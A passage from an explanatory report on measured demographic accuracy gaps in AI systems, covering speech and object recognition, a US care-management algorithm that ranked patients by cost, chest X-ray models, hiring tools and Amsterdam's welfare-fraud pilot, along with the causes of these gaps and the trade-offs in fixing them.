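A 2025 competition shows how much suitable training data can help speech recognition for people with speech disabilities. The Speech Accessibility Project gave competitors more than 400 hours of recordings from over 500 people with conditions such as Parkinson's disease and cerebral palsy. Of 22 teams, 12 achieved a lower word error rate than an older version of Whisper, and the best reached 8.1%, or about one word in twelve. Because speech varies enormously among people with these conditions, this average may hide much higher rates for those with the most severe impairments. The competition also had no comparison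 group of people without disabilities, so it could not measure the remaining gap.

### Objects in richer and poorer homes

Object recognition systems can be less accurate for some groups of people even when the photographs don't show their faces. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), de Vries, Misra and colleagues tested six systems, five of them commercial, on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household items from 264 homes in 54 countries. Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for those above $3,500. It was 15 to 20 points lower for photographs from Somalia and Burkina Faso than for those from the United States.

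Some objects look different in different homes. Soap may be a bar in a poor household and a pump bottle in a rich one, and the systems recognized the bottle more often. Other objects look the same everywhere but appear in unfamiliar surroundings, such as a toothbrush in a room with no sink. The researchers traced much of the problem to the training photographs, which came mostly from Europe and North America, partly because developers had searched for them in English.

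Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) compared nearly 100 vision models and found that accuracy differed by 7 to 20 points between world regions. Models that scored higher on standard tests often had larger regional gaps, because their accuracy had improved most where it was already high. These models are several generations behind today's, so the current gaps could be quite different in size.

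In 2025, Sony released a dataset of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories, which testers can use to investigate why models are less accurate for some groups. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues describe it in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*. All the participants consented and received payment. They reported their own pronouns, age and ancestry, and the records also cover features such as hairstyle, lighting and camera. Some models were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns, and the researchers linked this to the greater variety of their hairstyles, a likely cause they could not have identified from data on gender alone.

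### Weighing the explanations

The threshold strongly affects the size of a gap, but it doesn't create the underlying difference. The old and new police algorithms had very different gaps at similar overall rates of false matches, so something in the software itself must differ. A threshold can hide the difference only if the scores for right and wrong matches hardly overlap.

Poor images explain missed matches better than they explain false ones. The gaps in *Gender Shades* persisted in the good South African photographs, and the British test found large differences in false matches between groups even though every group's pictures were clear and taken under the same conditions.

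The evidence for unbalanced training data is indirect because companies seldom disclose what they train on. In NIST's 2019 tests, some algorithms from China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, while most Western algorithms had high ones. That would be hard to explain if East Asian faces were harder to tell apart. Recognition of disabled people's speech also improved after new recordings became available.

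Inherent differences in difficulty probably contribute to these gaps in some cases. Slurred speech contains less information about which word someone meant, and more training data can't fully restore it. But difficulty often depends on what a model has learned. A bar of soap is no harder to recognize than a pump bottle for a model trained on many images of both.

The clearest improvements have come when developers released new versions, as after *Gender Shades*, or when a customer switched to a better algorithm. False match gaps persist across the algorithms NIST tests. People also don't benefit from an improved product while an organization keeps using the old one. When the laboratory tested version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, the current version was 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec said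 its upgrades since 5.5 had greatly reduced the bias.

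## Measured gaps in systems that score and rank people

A system that ranks patients, job applicants or welfare claims is harder to test than one that recognizes faces. Testers have to check its predictions against medical bills, past hiring or caseworkers' decisions, and these records may reflect unequal treatment of groups.

### A care program that ranked patients by cost

Many US hospitals and insurers run programs that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and more appointments. Because the programs are expensive, they use algorithms to choose patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one such algorithm used across the country. They had the scores, bills and medical records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Scores in the top 3% qualified a patient automatically,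 and scores in the top 45% prompted the patient's doctor to consider the program.

| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost the next year, middle score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost the next year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions, at the cutoff for automatic selection | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The developers trained the algorithm to predict each patient's total medical costs. A tester who compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found the score well calibrated for both races. The search tools described earlier would probably have missed the problem too, because they start from a column of errors, and these would all have been errors in predicted cost. The disparity appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with patients' health.

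Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients may struggle to get to a clinic or take time off work, and some black patients distrust doctors or get worse treatment from them. An accurate prediction of cost therefore gives a black patient a lower score than an equally sick white patient. A count of conditions misses any that doctors haven't diagnosed, but examinations and lab tests also showed that black patients had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score.

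To estimate how many black patients the program was missing, the researchers ran a simulation:

1. Take the white patient just above the cutoff and the black patient just below it.
2. If the black patient has more chronic conditions, swap the two.
3. Repeat until the patients on either side of the cutoff are equally ill.

The swaps raised the black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu attribute this increase to replacing cost with a better measure of need, but the researchers tested that replacement separately, by training new models, and found a smaller effect.

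| What the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Top 3%'s share of all costs | Top 3%'s share of all chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The simulation raises the black share more than changing the target does because it uses the illnesses patients turned out to have, which a model can only estimate, and because it only replaces white patients with black ones. Changing the target still nearly doubled the black share.

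The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the target to a combination of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to build on this change in a future version of the algorithm.

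Doctors' judgment corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked people at random within each band of scores. The difference was not statistically significant.

### Missed illness in chest X-rays

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, looked for patients whom a model wrongly labels healthy. They built their models for the study, so the results don't describe a product in clinical use. They used three public collections totaling 707,626 X-rays from 129,819 patients. Only one collection recorded race and insurance.

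In that collection, the model missed illness more often in women, black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and patients on Medicaid, the US insurance program for people with low incomes. It often missed illness even more in patients who belonged to more than one of these groups. For example, it missed illness more often in Hispanic women than in white women. In another collection, from a research hospital that admits only patients with illnesses it is studying, the model missed illness most often in men and people over 80, though the sample of people over 80 was small.

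Groups with more missed illnesses generally had fewer false alarms. The researchers take this as evidence of selective underdiagnosis, since a model that was only worse at reading these patients' X-rays should make more errors of both kinds. But a single cutoff can also produce this pattern in any group with fewer sick members, such as the young. The model's "healthy" labels were right more often for women and younger people, so a tester who compared the precision of those labels would have reached the opposite conclusion about who was worse off. Missed illness seems the better measure for a model that decides whose X-ray a doctor reads first, because a sick patient labeled healthy waits longer whatever caused the error.

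The diagnoses used as correct answers may also be wrong. A program extracted them from medical records, and it may work less well for some groups. If doctors had overlooked illness in women, the extracted diagnoses would contain the same mistakes.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 X-rays in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. CheXzero is a research model that learned from X-rays paired with doctors' reports. It was about as accurate as the radiologists overall, but its rate of missed illness varied more by sex, age and race. The paper's p-values, one of them below 10⁻²⁰⁰, are too small to come from 666 images. The researchers probably calculated them from 1,000 resamplings of the data, in which case more resampling would have made them even smaller. The gaps may well be real, but these p-values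 don't measure how certain they are.

On a Spanish collection of chest X-rays, CheXzero's rate of missed findings differed between the sexes by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 findings. Between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80, the rate differed by more than 20 points for 45 of the 48. A patient's race could also be predicted from CheXzero's internal numbers much more accurately than radiologists could guess it. The model could therefore use race as a shortcut, but this result doesn't prove that it does.

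### What studies of medical products report

Products already on the market could have similar gaps, but few published studies would show them. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 studies of 252 radiology products. Only 77 gave both the number of patients and the product's performance for groups defined by sex, age or race, and only eight did so for race. Newer studies were no more likely to report performance by group. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no performance figures by age, sex or ethnicity for any of 20 products approved in Japan.

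Walston and colleagues calculate how badly a product could serve a group without lowering its average:

lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / group's share of patients

One widely studied chest X-ray product averaged 84% sensitivity, and women were 47% of the patients. If women were also 47% of the sick patients, the product could have detected only 66% of illness in women while detecting all of it in men. With the same average, it could have missed every case in a group that made up 14% of the sick patients. These figures are calculated limits, and the true gaps may be small.

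*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports no notable differences between an AI system and the first human reader in groups defined by age, ethnicity, poverty or breast density. The AI did about as well as the human reader within each group, but both may have done worse for some groups than for others. Some groups were also small. In a companion study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 25 of 29 groups had fewer than 300 positive cases.

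*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* reports a test of three general-purpose language models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 286 radiology cases, each with eight combinations of race and sex. Ten results showed significantly lower accuracy for one of four racial groups, and four of those ten were for black patients. An even split would give each group two or three, so this is weak evidence that the models are least accurate for black patients. No significant differences remained when the prompt told the models to reason step by step.

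### Hiring tools that pass when all jobs are combined

An audit that uses the right measure can still miss a disparity if it combines results it should keep separate. In an invented example, one tool screens applicants for two jobs.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 280 of 400 (70%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 1.40 |
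| Finance job | 120 of 400 (30%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 0.60 |
| Both jobs | 400 of 800 (50%) | 400 of 800 (50%) | 1.00 |

The combined ratio is a perfect 1.00, although the tool recommends black applicants for the finance job far less often than white ones.

Pooling results across jobs can hide the fact that a tool disadvantages one group for every job. Suppose a tool recommends 80% of white and 60% of black applicants for one job, and 40% and 30% for another. The black rate is 0.75 times the white rate for both jobs. If 800 of 1,000 black applicants apply for the first job, 800 of 1,000 white applicants apply for the second, and the rest of each group applies for the other job, the tool recommends 54% of all black applicants and 48% of all white ones. It appears to favor black applicants because more of them applied for the job with higher recommendation rates.

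Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found that pooling had hidden disparities in a real system. They obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The vendor, pymetrics, had applicants play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and planning, and then recommended or rejected them. Their analysis had three steps:

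1. Calculate each racial group's recommendation rate for all positions together. The rates were 52.5% for black, 53.3% for Asian, 56.8% for Hispanic and 58.3% for white applicants. The lowest ratio, for black applicants, was 0.90, well above the usual US threshold of 0.8.
2. Repeat the calculation for each position, comparing each group with whichever group did best there. Count a position as having adverse impact if the ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is statistically significant.
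3. Correct for the number of positions tested, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

After the correction, 10.6% of positions had adverse impact on black applicants, and these positions received 26% of black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% and 15%. If the tool had recommended both groups at the highest rate of any group in each of these positions, it would have recommended 11,513 more applications from black people and 29,320 more from Asian people.

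Adverse impact on black applicants also varied by occupation, appearing in 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions, 14.7% of management positions and 3.1% of sales positions. Each of these categories had fewer than 70 positions, so the ranking of occupations is uncertain.

Comparing every group with the best-placed one makes the others look somewhat worse by chance. That probably doesn't explain the overall result, because only 0.5% of positions had adverse impact on white applicants. More positions may be affected than the study found, since about 60% of applicants hadn't reported their race and the researchers excluded positions with too little data.

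The study measures outcomes rather than errors. The researchers didn't know who would have done a job well, so they can't say how often the tool wrongly rejected good applicants from each group. In the US, adverse impact can start an investigation but doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.

They recommend that auditors calculate ratios for each position. New York's guidance for its hiring audits instead appears to merge data across positions and employers.

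An audit can also miss a gap if it checks only who gets hired. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examines Barcelona's public employment agency, where women made up 51.5% of registered job seekers and 49.8% of people hired, which was not a significant difference. But the ratio between the sexes' shortlisting rates was 0.79 for jobs with mid-range salaries and 0.76 for full-time jobs.

Neither study measured disparities by disability, and the Stanford study covered only race. According to Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Derek Mobley alleges discrimination by race, age and disability in *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit against a large supplier of hiring software. He says that companies using Workday's software passed him over for more than 100 positions. The judge has ruled that Workday can count as an employer under federal discrimination law,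 but Mobley's allegations remain unproven. One person's rejections can't show how often the software rejects older or disabled applicants compared with others who are equally qualified.

### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam tried to deal with unequal errors before it put Smart Check into use, a model that scored welfare applications to select which ones investigators should examine for mistakes or fraud. An investigation can delay payments, and officials may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 facts such as a person's assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, age and nationality.

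Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the tests in detail. The city ran the journalists' analyses on its own data and gave them the totals. The original model's results by nationality were as follows.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
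| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second row as its measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to face one. But the figures imply that 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants in the data did need an investigation, so a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants could be wrongly flagged. Among applicants who had done nothing to justify an investigation, non-Dutch people were 70% more likely to be flagged, a much larger disparity than the city's measure showed.

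To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had justified an investigation, it gave less weight to those of people with non-Western nationalities and more to those of people with Western nationalities. Among the remaining cases, it did the opposite. This nearly closed the gap by nationality on the test data, but it widened an existing gap for full-time parents, whom the city's own bias analysis did not cover.

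In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the new model. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the original pattern. It also sent more people for investigation but was not noticeably better than caseworkers at finding problems. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cutoff was too low, because more than half of the training cases had justified an investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A higher cutoff could have reduced investigations, but the reversal is harder to explain.

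The project summary on the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, by contrast, reports that the model seemed to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and calls the bias analysis inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports published its figures, which makes its account of performance easier to check. But the city may be right that the pilot was too small to show whether the model was biased. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 11% of them and 9% of the men. The women's rate would be 22% higher, but the confidence interval for the 2-point gap would run from about −1 to 5 percentage points.

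The alderman in charge stopped the pilot in November 2023. It had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consulting firm, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city went back to caseworkers, who in the city's earlier tests had also been more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### Predicting who will drop out

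Wisconsin's schools have used a statewide system since the 2010s to predict which pupils won't graduate on time. In 2023 the news organization The Markup reported that, by the state's own analysis, the false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for black pupils than for white ones. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) found the predictions highly accurate, including for pupils from underrepresented backgrounds. Both findings can be true because a score can rank people well within each group and still produce unequal false alarm rates at a shared cutoff, as COMPAS did. The researchers also found no evidence that a decade of predictions had raised graduation rates.

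*Inside the Black Box* (Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues, 2024) used a national survey of US students to build research models that predict who will complete a bachelor's degree.

| | Black | Hispanic | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates the model expected to fail | 19% | 21% | 12% | 6% |
| Non-graduates the model expected to succeed | 33% | 28% | 65% | 73% |

A college that used such a model for admissions would turn away black and Hispanic students who would have graduated, and if it used the model to offer tutoring, it would overlook most of the white and Asian students who needed help.

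These results concern race, and the Open University example described earlier came without error rates by disability or region.

### Three causes of unequal errors

The clearest cause of the disparity in the care-management algorithm is that it was trained to predict cost instead of illness. More data on black patients would have made its cost predictions more accurate without making them a better guide to illness. To detect this kind of problem, testers need to compare the predictions with an outcome that the developers didn't train on, such as blood pressure.

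The hiring tool may have a similar fault. Pymetrics trained each model to pick out applicants who played the games as the employer's current staff did, but resembling current staff is not the same as being good at the job. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, told Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that she guessed behavior in the games acts as a stand-in for race, but stressed that the study has no evidence about causes.

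A model may fail a group because it was trained on too little data about that group, which more examples can fix. A developer can check for this by training the model several times with increasing numbers of people from the group. If the group's error rate falls from 30% to 25% and then to 21% as the number doubles twice, collecting more data is likely to help. If it stays close to 30%, the cause is probably something else.

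Evidence from chest X-rays suggests that changing the training data can narrow gaps between groups. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that this reduced the difference in false negative rates between black patients on Medicaid and white patients by 33%, but the same table lists a reduction of only 14% in the difference in true positive rates. The true positive rate is one minus the false negative rate, so the two differences should have shrunk equally, and the figures don't reliably show how large the improvement was.

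Sometimes the inputs predict less well for one group than for others. A patient who seldom sees a doctor has a short medical record, which gives a model little information to use even if it trains on a million such patients. The credit scores discussed earlier likewise predicted default best for white people. An organization can fix this by adding better information, for example by examining patients directly or counting rent payments as evidence that someone pays their bills. If no better information exists, it can send uncertain cases to a person or decide against using a model.

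A system can have more than one of these faults. Amsterdam's model learned from caseworkers' judgments, which the city admitted were subjective, so its target may have been biased against some groups. The 15 facts it used may also have been less informative about some applicants than others.

### What it costs to close a gap

Changing what a model predicts is the fix with the strongest evidence, but in a program with a fixed number of places, it means some people lose theirs to others. In the care-management experiment, retraining the model to predict chronic conditions reduced the white share of the top group from 86% to 73%. The new group accounted for more illness and less spending. A hospital that wants to help the sickest patients should welcome this change, but an insurer that mainly wants to save money might not.

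Reweighting, the method Amsterdam used, aims to reduce a gap without establishing its cause. It reduced the nationality gap on the test data, but full-time parents were worse off and the improvement did not carry over to live use. Gándara and colleagues also found that common methods for reducing bias generally failed to remove the racial disparities in their college predictions. Developers can still try reweighting, but they should repeat the test for every group, including those the correction wasn't meant to affect, and again once the system is in use.

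A separate cutoff for each group can equalize one kind of error, but usually increases another. *Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity* describes a research model for detecting obstructive lung disease in X-rays. Its sensitivity was 32 percentage points lower for Asian patients than for white patients. Its specificity, the share of healthy people correctly identified as healthy, was 14 points higher for Asian patients. A lower cutoff for Asian patients would catch more disease but also send more healthy Asian patients for tests.

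Equalizing both kinds of error is harder. Suppose that to detect 90% of the illness in each group, a model must give false alarms to 10% of healthy people in group A and 30% in group B. At that level of detection, developers can equalize the error rates only by giving healthy people in group A more false alarms, which doesn't help group B. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues doubt that it is ethical to make a model worse for one group in this way.

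The paper also points out that the number of cutoffs multiplies with each attribute. Its main dataset has two sexes, five age bands, six racial categories and three types of insurance, which makes 180 combinations. Native American patients make up only 0.29% of the images, so many combinations would have too few people to set a cutoff reliably. In hiring, US law forbids employers to use different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment tests.
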